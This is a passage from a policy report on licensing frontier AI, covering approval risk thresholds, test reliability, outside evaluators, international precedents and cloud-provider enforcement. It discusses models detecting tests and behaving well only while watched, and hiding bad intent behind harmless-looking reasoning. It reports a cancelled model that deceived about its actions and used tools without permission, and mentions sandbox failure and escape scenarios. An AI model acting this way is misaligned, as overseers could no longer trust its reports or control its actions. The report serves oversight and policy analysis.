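The applicant's burden of proof means little until the law also sets an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to deploy the model. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about what is sufficient, so a licensing body would need a more exact standard.

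One approach is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let H be the harm from approving a dangerous model, B the benefit lost by refusing a safe one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. Approval has the lower expected cost if p × H is less than (1 − p) × B, which means:

p < B / (B + H)

If approving a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the authority should approve only when the chance of danger is below 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Governments will disagree about how bad each mistake is, but they could agree on a limit and publish it.

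The amount of evidence could also rise with the model's abilities. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. It would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L

L is the average prediction error from the scaling law described earlier, and a lower L means a better model. An error of 1.6 gives a perplexity of about 5, equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens.

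Perplexity is convenient because developers already measure it during training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. An authority would have to run the measurement itself on texts that the developers had never seen.

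### What a clean test result proves

A model that passes its tests may still be dangerous. How likely this is depends on three numbers: the share of models that are dangerous (d), the share of dangerous models that the tests catch (s) and the share of safe models that they wrongly flag (f). For a model with a clean result:

chance of danger = d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

In the table, 10% of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the tests wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. The second column shows what happens if dangerous models often recognise that they are being tested and behave well until the test ends.

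| | Tests catch 80% of dangerous models | Tests catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous | 20/830, or 2.4% | 60/870, or 6.9% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 80/170, or 47% | 40/130, or 31% |

With a limit of 5%, the authority could approve a model that passes the tests in the first case but not in the second. With a limit of 1%, passing these tests would not be enough for approval in either case. More than half of flagged models are safe in both cases, so the developer needs a chance to explain the result or repeat the test.

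More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. If two tests of the better kind were independent, clean results on both would cut the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.5%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the other, in which case the second result adds almost no evidence.

Nobody knows what share of models are dangerous, and all the figures here are invented for illustration. If 1% are dangerous, a model that passes the better tests still has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If 30% are, the chance is 8.7%. A regulator could therefore reach very different conclusions by changing the share it assumes, so it should publish that assumption with its decision.

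### How reliable the tests were in 2026

Even a basic measure of ability can be unstable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR produced three incompatible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. If a licence required more safeguards above a certain time horizon, the choice of estimate could have determined whether the model needed them.

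Awareness of being tested is harder to deal with, because a dangerous model that always recognises a test produces the same results as a safe one. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track this awareness and set levels at which it blocks further progress. The main way to detect it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The guidelines advise against letting automated graders see that reasoning during training, because a model could learn to make it look harmless and misbehave anyway.

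This source of evidence may be getting weaker. In September, Pachocki acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. An authority could make readable reasoning a condition of approval. OpenAI proposed something similar in November, with criteria for the first threshold that would focus on how well people can monitor the model.

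The best evidence that tests can work is OpenAI's decision in late September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

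The decision shows that tests can find serious faults before release and that a company will sometimes act on them even when doing so is against its interests. It does not show how many faults the tests missed. OpenAI also judged the new model against the previous one, which makes a decline easy to notice. But if the previous model was already too dangerous, being no worse than it is a poor standard for a licence.

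### Trade secrets, staff and time

Reviewers cannot test a safety case without seeing how the developer works. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, depending on the evaluation, the assessors receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. He thinks the assessors are well chosen but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

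Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is a useful model for handling secrets. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

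A licensing authority would need stronger rights to information. It could let applicants withhold details from the public but not from its own reviewers, and it could treat a refusal to confirm a fact as a gap in the application. The 2025 draft agreement would require all the training code and data, which are also what a rival country would most like to steal. Because of the risk of theft, *Certified Safe* recommends strict information security and staff vetting at the regulator.

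Employees need to know what they may tell a reviewer. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn and accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an external review group, without following the proper procedures. The researchers say they acted within their duties. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A licensing law could prevent some of these disputes by naming officials any employee may speak to, regardless of company policy.

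Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. They will examine whether training encouraged the models to undermine their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. At that rate, reviewing ten models a year would take 20 full-time reviewers for this one danger. Assessing the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and theft would require other specialists.

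A large regulator could cover these numbers, but time is a tighter limit. A four-month review would take longer than the 87 days of pre-training in the earlier example, so reviewers would have to start before the run and continue during it. Mark and Scher expect ordinary US administrative procedure to be too slow for AI. Congress could set the burden of proof and the acceptable risk in law, and let the regulator update the list of tests without making a new formal rule each time.

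### When the deadline passes

A deadline protects the developer from endless delay, but the law has to specify what happens if the authority misses it. The history of American drug regulation, which *Certified Safe* uses as a warning, shows how much this default can matter. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. Congress then gave the agency 180 days and barred companies from selling a new drug until the agency approved it.

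For the most dangerous models, an application should count as refused if the authority does not respond in time. Otherwise, an understaffed authority would end up approving applications it had no time to read. Waiting with 50,000 chips idle would cost a developer $144 million over 60 days and $432 million over 180 days, based on the earlier figure of $72 million for every 30 days. A developer can avoid most of this cost by applying early, while the chips are doing other work.

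The law could soften the rule by letting the developer continue work it already has permission to do. For example, a company waiting for approval to release a model could keep testing it in isolation. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and from when, because US courts may require fair procedure before the government takes an entitlement away. A right to a decision by a fixed date would be easier to honour than a right to train.

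### Whether any present evidence could be enough

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align advanced models with human values. If they are right, a longer application would not help, because no applicant could supply that knowledge. Mowshowitz supports OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. Robinson argues that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineers, although an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than a meltdown. Aviation and nuclear engineers also learned much of what they know from accidents, and nobody can collect that kind of evidence about a catastrophe that people might not survive.

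Supporters of licensing can reply that the authority can ask for evidence in proportion to what the developer wants to do, without settling whether the model is safe in every use. If good isolation makes approving a dangerous model for a contained run only four times as bad as refusing a safe one, the authority can accept up to a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. It could then approve a run even if one such model in ten proves dangerous. For public release of the same model, the limit might be 1%, and the developer would need much better evidence. In November, OpenAI similarly proposed capability limits that could rise as confidence in safety methods grows.

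This reply depends on the isolation working, and OpenAI's sandbox failed in July even though the company had tested it. For models near the present level, an authority could allow for such failures by requiring several barriers and repeated attempts to break them. But if a system is far more capable than people, testers may not think of the methods it would use. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If the applicant bears the burden of proof, an authority would have to refuse such a system until somebody could explain why the barriers would hold.

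Several countries would also have to agree on what counts as good evidence, or a safety case that failed in one could succeed in another. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Its members will know the technology well, but they will also be writing standards that they later have to meet themselves.

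## International bodies that already approve activities in advance

International licensing of AI would require governments to let an outside body refuse something that they or their companies want to do. Six existing international arrangements come closest to this, and most include a real power to refuse. But they cover much narrower activities than frontier AI, and governments have protected their most important interests from them.

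In 2023, OpenAI compared its proposed AI authority to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency is not among the six because national regulators license reactors, and it does not. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. Its founding statute mentions approving reactor designs, but only for projects the agency assists or where the countries involved ask it to apply safeguards. An AI agency modeled on it would therefore carry out inspections, and each country would still decide which models its developers could train.

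### Ballast-water systems

Shipping provides the clearest example of an international licence. Ships take in seawater as ballast to stay stable and release it elsewhere, which can spread invasive species. A 2004 convention requires ships to manage this water. Some treatment systems kill organisms with "active substances", such as chlorine compounds, which could themselves harm the sea. Under the convention, these systems need approval from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), as its *List of ballast water management systems that make use of Active Substances* (2026) explains.

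A government must submit the manufacturer's application. An expert group then assesses whether the system could pose an unreasonable risk to the environment, human health, property or resources. According to IMO's *BWM Technologies*, manufacturers' fees fund this group. A committee of IMO member governments decides on the application.

A system needs Basic Approval and then Final Approval from the IMO before a national authority certifies it for use on ships. This resembles the staged permission proposed for AI. When the committee gave its first two Basic Approvals in March 2006, it asked the national authorities to allow tests on board only after the developers had dealt with the experts' concerns.

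The most recent Final Approval went to the Blue Ocean Shield Electrolytic Chlorination system, which a Chinese company makes and Denmark submitted. It received Basic Approval on 11 April 2025 and Final Approval almost 13 months later, on 1 May 2026. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-fourth session* (2026) records that the committee accepted the experts' recommendation and asked Denmark to verify that the manufacturer followed the experts' remaining advice.

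From March 2006 to May 2026, the committee granted 65 Basic and 55 Final Approvals, or about six a year. The IMO's list omits refusals, so it does not give a refusal rate, but it does suggest some delays. Riviera's *Six systems seek approval* named eight systems that were seeking one of the two approvals in May 2015. Six received it at that month's meeting, and another received it 11 months later. The last, ClearBal, waited 17 months for Basic Approval and had not received Final Approval by May 2026. The list refers to later applications for both delayed systems, so they may have had to apply again, but it gives no reasons.

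A shipowner cannot use an unapproved system to comply with the convention. Port inspectors can check the ship's certificates and test its water. DNV (2026), a company that certifies ships, reports that the IMO committee has approved plans to sample leftover active substances every year and to run biological tests at some of a ship's regular surveys.

The evidence is still incomplete after 20 years. A group of testing organisations told the committee in 2026 that a lack of studies on the by-products of treatment made it hard to assess their risks thoroughly. The committee can tolerate some uncertainty because the chemicals it approves have mostly local effects. It could tolerate less when approving a model that could attack computers worldwide.

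### Seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A government, or a company that a member country sponsors, submits a plan of work for either exploration or commercial mining. A Legal and Technical Commission of experts reviews the plan and advises the Council (Ocean News, *International Seabed Authority’s Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight*, 2026). The Council, made up of 36 countries, then decides whether to approve the plan.

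The voting rules favour the applicant. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its four chambers, according to *Towards the abyss*. Three of these chambers have four members each, so two countries in one of them could save a plan that the other 34 opposed. If the Council does not decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Governments agreed on these rules in 1994 to win over industrial countries, which had feared that a large majority of developing countries would obstruct their companies.

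The International Seabed Authority has plenty of experience with exploration. It recorded that its Council considered seven applications for five-year extensions in December 2021. Ocean Mining Intel's *Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations on the Mining Code* reports that the Council approved six more extensions in 2026.

The International Seabed Authority has yet to approve a commercial mine, mainly because governments have not finished the rules. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) found that Council members generally agreed nobody should mine commercially until they had adopted rules, although one country intended to sponsor an application after July 2023. Governments have since disagreed about what else must come first. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that in 2025 many wanted to activate a commission on the economic effects of mining before the first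 approval. Countries that oppose an activity can delay it for years in this way without voting to refuse it.

The enforcement rules are also unfinished. The Authority can suspend or end a contract after serious violations, and a sponsoring country can be liable if it fails to properly supervise the company it sponsors. But in March 2026 governments were still negotiating how penalties should work and which of the Authority's organs should handle emergency orders, according to the International Seabed Authority (2026). Some also wanted to discuss whether parent companies should be liable.

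The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, and the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied to the US government for permission to mine in international waters. If a powerful country issues its own permits, companies can try to bypass the international body.

### Research with live smallpox virus

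Two laboratories are authorised to keep the smallpox virus, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR in Koltsovo, Russia. The World Health Organization (WHO) has overseen all research with the live virus through an expert committee since 1999, according to a WHO page.

The laboratories propose projects, a scientific subcommittee reviews them, and the full committee advises WHO. Walgate reported in *Gene manipulation for variola?* that the committee voted in 2004 to let researchers insert a fluorescent marker into the smallpox virus to speed up drug tests. Miller pointed out in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that WHO still had to approve the idea. According to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024), the research must benefit public health, and WHO's member countries must have access to the resulting treatments and vaccines.

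The oversight can be detailed. The programme for 2020 to 2023, which WHO presented in slides, set the number of virus samples to sequence at each laboratory. However, applications are often routine. According to WHO, every live-virus project that the subcommittee approved in 2013 and 2014 extended an earlier one. These records do not give a refusal rate. The closest thing to a refusal came in 2019, when the committee judged that developing safer vaccines required no live virus beyond the studies it had already approved. PHM, a network of health campaigners, cites this judgement in arguing for the destruction of the remaining stocks.

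WHO relies on inspections of both laboratories and on annual reports to the World Health Assembly, the meeting of all its member countries. The Assembly's resolutions on smallpox are not a treaty, so if the United States or Russia ignored a refusal, it would face political criticism but no legal penalty. Both have accepted the arrangement, partly because it lets them keep their stocks. The Assembly has repeatedly put off destroying the virus. In 2024 it again endorsed keeping the stocks, and it plans to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

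Inspecting two buildings is easy, but it does not reveal smallpox kept elsewhere. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a US government laboratory in Maryland. Controlling physical stocks also matters less as scientists get better at building viruses from genetic data. According to WHO, the committee noted at its 2021 meeting that a laboratory had reconstructed the virus behind COVID-19 from its published sequence before the laboratory's country had reported a case. Better training methods would weaken controls on AI chips in the same way.

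### Dangerous experiments under the Euratom Treaty

On paper, Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty, the 1957 treaty that created a common European framework for nuclear energy, is the closest precedent for licensing a training run, because it requires advance permission for research that could endanger neighbouring countries. Before a "particularly dangerous" experiment, a member country must plan extra health and safety measures and obtain the European Commission's opinion on them. If the experiment could affect other member countries, *Article 34* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) also requires the Commission's assent.

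The country applies to the Commission, which decides whether to approve. A government that went ahead without approval would break the treaty, and the Commission could take that government to the EU's Court of Justice.

The best-known dispute over Article 34 began in 1995, when France resumed nuclear weapons tests in French Polynesia. The Commission concluded that the tests posed no perceptible risk of significant radiation exposure, so Article 34 did not apply and France did not need its assent. Residents of Tahiti asked an EU court to suspend the tests, but the court's president dismissed the request because the Commission's decision did not concern them individually. In 2005, in a case about a British naval reactor, the Court of Justice ruled that the treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy, which excludes weapons tests.

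There is no well-known case of the Commission refusing assent. The treaty does not define "particularly dangerous", which let the Commission avoid a confrontation with France by deciding that the tests did not qualify. An AI treaty that required approval for "dangerous" training runs would let its body avoid confrontations in the same way. A powerful government would find it harder to argue that a run of 10^26 FLOP was below a compute threshold of 10^25.

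### Ozone-depleting chemicals and narcotic drugs

The last two arrangements approve amounts. The Montreal Protocol bans most uses of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but its members can vote to exempt a use. For the pesticide methyl bromide, a government had to show that farmers lacked a feasible alternative and that going without it would significantly disrupt a market. An expert panel reviewed each request, and all the members decided at their annual meeting how many tonnes to allow.

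The members often allowed less than a government had asked for. For 2005, the United States requested about 10,750 tonnes and received about 9,550, or 11% less. Its last exemption, for 2016, was about 235 tonnes. The members could steadily reduce the amounts because farmers were switching to other treatments.

A country that exceeds its exemption violates the protocol. Members report their production and trade each year, license imports and exports, and restrict trade with countries outside the agreement. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air, but no comparable measurement would reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant and foam ingredient, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

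The International Narcotics Control Board oversees the legal supply of drugs such as morphine under a 1961 convention. Each year governments estimate how much they will need for medicine and science. The Board's 13 independent experts confirm the figures or ask for changes. If a government disagrees, the Board can publish its own estimate, and it sets one for any country that sends none. A government whose needs grow can submit a supplementary estimate during the year.

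If a country exceeds its total, the Board can notify the exporting countries, which must stop shipments for the rest of the year except where patients urgently need them. Readers cannot tell from the published totals how often the Board first persuaded a government to lower its figure. The Board sets the overall limit and leaves national authorities to license drug companies and approve individual factories within it. It has no such control over illegal producers, who do not submit estimates.

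For AI, a similar board could confirm how many advanced chips each country may import, or how much compute its developers may use for frontier training. These amounts would be easier to check than the quality of a country's rules, which Belfield's chip agreement depends on. But checking them would not show whether a project is safe or dangerous.

### How the six compare with frontier AI

The entries in this table are rough judgements:

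| | Applicants | Speed of the technology | Commercial value | Military value | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballast water | Dozens of manufacturers, through governments | Slow | Moderate | Very low | Fairly easy, because ships visit ports |
| Seabed mining | About 20 governments and companies | Slow | Possibly high, but unproven | Indirect, through the metals | Harder, because sites are remote and deep |
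| Smallpox | Two laboratories | Slow for research, fast for gene synthesis | Low | High, but a treaty bans biological weapons | Easy at the two sites, hard elsewhere |
| Euratom | Very few governments | Slow | Low | High, but excluded since 2005 | Easy for explosions, harder for laboratory work |
| Ozone exemptions | A limited number of governments each year | Slow | Moderate and shrinking | Low | Fairly easy, with help from air measurements |
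| Narcotic drugs | Nearly every government | Slow | High | Low | Easy for legal trade, hard for illegal production |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mostly under two governments | Very fast | Very high | High | Fairly easy for large runs, hard for small runs and for abilities |

A licensing body for the largest AI training runs might not have many more applications than the IMO, which handles about six approvals a year. Each would take much more work, but other bodies have shown that an outside panel can examine confidential technical evidence and advise governments on it. Having few applicants is only a limited advantage, though, since the narcotics system manages to cover nearly every country.

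Frontier AI differs from all six in speed. The 13 months between the two approvals for Blue Ocean Shield would be a very long wait for an AI developer. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than two-thirds in that time. A committee of governments that meets once or twice a year could set the standards, but permanent staff would have to make the individual decisions. Governments would then have to trust those staff more than they trust the IMO's experts, who only give advice.

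An approved product also needs to stay roughly the same. A chemical that passes a toxicity test has the same properties on every ship, whereas further training can change an approved model within weeks.

### The argument by analogy

The argument from these cases for an AI licensing body is that governments already let international bodies refuse activities that could harm other countries. Frontier AI could also cause such harm, so governments could accept an international licence for it too.

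The six cases show that prior approval is possible in international law. They are poor evidence of how likely governments are to agree to it for AI, because the list includes only arrangements that governments accepted. An estimate of that likelihood would also have to count the proposals that failed. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed an international authority with power to license nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

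The reasons governments agreed are more informative. In three of the cases, approval gives the applicant something it wants. A ballast-water company gains access to a worldwide market, a mining company gets exclusive rights to a site, and a country with a confirmed estimate can import morphine. AI developers can already train and sell their models, so a new licence would mostly restrict them. The trade rules that Trager and colleagues propose would make AI licensing more like the ballast-water system, but mainly for countries that depend on foreign markets.

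Refusal also rarely harmed a country much. Shipowners could buy a different treatment system, and some systems use only filters and ultraviolet light, so they do not need this approval. Farmers could gradually replace methyl bromide. A refused training run might have no substitute, and rivals could move ahead while the developer waited.

Timing may also have helped, because governments created the seabed system before anyone had a profitable mine to lose. This adds a political reason to the safety case for regulating AI early, since each year of growth gives companies and their governments more to protect. The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful precedent, because governments negotiated it when ozone-depleting chemicals were already big business. But they had scientific evidence of the damage, and manufacturers expected to sell substitutes.

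The analogy is weakest on military value. Of the two cases where the activity had high military value, one involved weapons that another treaty had already banned, and in the other a court exempted military uses from the rules. An AI agreement could also exempt military uses, as Trager and colleagues propose, but the same frontier model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers, so a government could avoid the licence by calling a training run military. Including military runs would close this gap, but none of the six cases suggests that a great power would accept foreign approval of its own weapons research.

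The large countries also limited how much each system could hurt them. The United States and Russia kept their smallpox stocks, industrial countries won favourable voting rules for seabed mining, and France carried out its nuclear tests without asking for assent. The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that the United States will accept a cut to something it formally requested, but the product involved was only a pesticide.

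Governments have been most willing to let an outside body approve exceptions to a ban they already support. Scher and colleagues' draft is also a ban with exceptions. But the Montreal Protocol's members had agreed to phase out methyl bromide before they argued about exemptions, whereas neither the United States nor China has agreed to stop training frontier models.

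## Cloud providers and data centres as enforcers

Every form of licensing depends on someone being able to detect and stop training runs that lack permission. A licensing body sees only the developers that apply, but the owner of a data centre knows who is using its chips and for how long, and can switch them off. Many proposals therefore give part of the enforcement to compute providers, the companies that own or rent out data centres.

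*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of this role. It compares compute providers with banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Compute providers should be easier to supervise in one respect, because far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can operate a bank.

### A provider's duties

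Suppose a customer asks a cloud company for 50,000 chips for 56 days, enough for a run of 9.6×10^25 FLOP. The provider first has to find out who the customer is. It already collects names, bank details and login locations, but a determined customer can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the checks banks make on high-risk clients, such as finding out who ultimately owns the company. Few customers need this many chips, so a provider could investigate each one.

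The provider then has to work out whether the job needs a licence. If the customer claims that it only wants to run an existing model, the provider can test this without reading the customer's code or data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, pass data between them in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. In research they cite, software that used such signals could tell ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy.

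The researchers doubted that the software would do as well in a commercial data centre, because they had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider checks 1,000 large jobs a year, 20 of which need a licence, software that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction will flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 jobs that don't need one. The signals also change as training methods change. Reinforcement learning would probably look partly like ordinary use of a finished model, because the model generates its own attempts.

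Measuring the size of a job is easier, because billing records give the number of chips and hours, which set an upper limit on the compute. Counters on the chips can give a more exact figure. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the speed in FLOP/s as well as the total compute, because a customer could divide one run among several providers.

If a training run needs a licence, the provider would withhold access to the chips until the customer proves that it has one. The simplest proof would be a licence number issued by whichever authority approved the run. The provider would look up the number in a register and check that the company, data centre, dates and maximum FLOP match the order.

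If the customer's use later differs from what the licence allows, the provider reports it to the regulator and can also slow the job, stop it or close the account. Providers can already cut off a customer, but they cannot yet block a specific model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues separate checking from enforcement because a government may have evidence that the provider lacks, or may prefer a different penalty.

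Finally, the provider keeps records so that investigators can link a run to a company after an incident. These records show how large a job is but little about what a model is doing. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a provider checking licences would probably have seen an approved customer using its usual chips.

### What the law requires in 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to have a licence for a training run, so cloud companies there have no licences to check. The EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers.

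A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. It also directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The department proposed detailed rules in early 2024. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order showed that governments can administer such reporting requirements, though nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to deceive the provider.

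US export controls come closer to a compulsory check, because they now also cover chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. A provider has to know who its customers are to apply these limits, but the limits depend on the customer's nationality and not on the safety of the training run.

### Developers that own their data centres

Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so under this system they would be checking themselves. OpenAI has close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that both sides of such a partnership profit from rapid progress, so they have a strong incentive to collude on false reports.

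They would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by claiming to have no customer. They also suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and a licence for the compute provider. These measures could work, but they rely on government inspectors, whom the cloud system was partly meant to replace. Independent cloud companies are more useful for watching new or smaller developers that rent chips from them.

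Electricity suppliers could provide another outside check, because they know how much power a site uses. A data centre with 50,000 H100-class chips draws about 50 megawatts. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as climate simulations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published figures for how often this check would raise a false alarm.

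### Providers outside the treaty

A developer that fails to get a licence at home could rent chips in a country that has not joined the treaty. Heim and colleagues suggest allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that supervise their compute providers, a condition similar to Belfield's. The restriction would work only while treaty members led in making those chips, and it could damage the American chip industry.

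The opposite problem arises when a company from a non-member country rents chips inside the treaty area. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the one by Scher and colleagues restricts such access, and only two would make compute providers check their customers' identities. Proposals that control physical chips but not remote access to them could let foreign developers legally avoid the controls.

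A provider that works in several countries may also receive conflicting orders. American law can require it to hand over data stored in Europe, while the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider report to the government of its customer's home country, and that this government then share some information with its partners.

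### Customer privacy

Developers will worry that a foreign government could use these checks to steal their methods. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese companies to help the country's intelligence services when asked. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A French developer might therefore distrust a provider from either country.

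Heim and colleagues would limit most checks to chip numbers, running times, power use and network traffic. Providers would send information to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects trade secrets, but the regulator then depends on the provider to judge what is suspicious.

One proposal for more detailed checks is confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a chip runs the job and produces a signed statement about it. The statement could prove, for example, that the developer ran a certain safety test, without giving the provider the model or the results of other tests. Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary hardware. In 2024, however, nobody had fully proved the method in commercial use, and researchers had studied its use in training less than its use with finished models.

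### Mistaken suspensions

If a provider wrongly stops a run on 50,000 chips, the developer loses $2.4 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, but can usually resume the run from a recent checkpoint. Stopping a model that is already in use could do more harm, because customers such as hospitals would lose access without warning. Heim and colleagues call for an appeals and corrections process but do not work out the details.

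A provider's response should depend on the evidence. If a customer starts a very large training run and cannot produce a licence number, the provider can stop the run quickly, because the regulator's register shows whether it is licensed. If classification software has only flagged an unusual pattern, the provider should first ask the customer to explain it, since most such alarms could be false.

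A provider that pays a fine for every violation it misses, but nothing for a mistaken suspension, will suspend too many customers. If it must compensate customers for every mistaken suspension, it may hesitate to suspend anyone. The law could protect a provider from liability when it follows the regulator's instructions and make the regulator pay for mistakes those instructions cause.

### The limit of 16 chips

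Compute providers can supervise only the chips they own. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban anyone from keeping a connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored data centres. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups, move them into declared sites and list them in a register. Owners would keep their chips, and a small company whose chips had to move to a larger data centre could go on using them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

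The limit is meant to make large secret runs too slow to be worthwhile. If each chip sustains 4×10^14 FLOP/s, 16 of them deliver 6.4×10^15 FLOP/s:

| Amount of training | Meaning in the draft | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Most further training allowed for an older model | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Larger runs are forbidden | 5 years |

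Scher and colleagues give shorter times, a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, because they assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which doubles their peak speed, and that they reach half of that peak.

The hardware limit helps enforce the ban much more than it helps enforce the duty to apply for approval. In 90 days, 16 chips can perform 5×10^22 FLOP, five times the level above which a run needs approval. A developer could therefore break the agreement by training without approval on chips that nobody was monitoring.

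The draft also limits the total memory of the 16 chips to 1,280 gigabytes. The largest open-weight models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, according to Barnett, and ordinary training needs several times as much memory as the model. The 16 chips could therefore run such a model but would struggle to retrain it.

The 16-chip limit will weaken as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after three years 16 chips could train a model that matches today's 10^24 FLOP model in 67 days instead of five years. A lower limit would restore some of the delay, but Scher and colleagues expect even the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce.

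### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, governments will lose the ability to find hidden chips before they lose other means of enforcement. Inspectors can monitor a declared chip whatever the threshold, and governments can track new chips from the factory because only a few companies make the most advanced parts. Chips already bought and hidden are harder to control.

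Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think better records could reduce the remaining 4.5 million to around a million. Less is known about where the chips are. The data centres Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of them, though it had looked only for large sites.

Satellites can help because large data centres need unusual cooling equipment. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all of those below. They admit that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The next table combines their findings with the time each facility would need for a run, again at 4×10^14 FLOP/s per chip:

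| H100-class chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | A very large site that is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | Cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 10 months | 79 years | A shipping container with no distinctive equipment |

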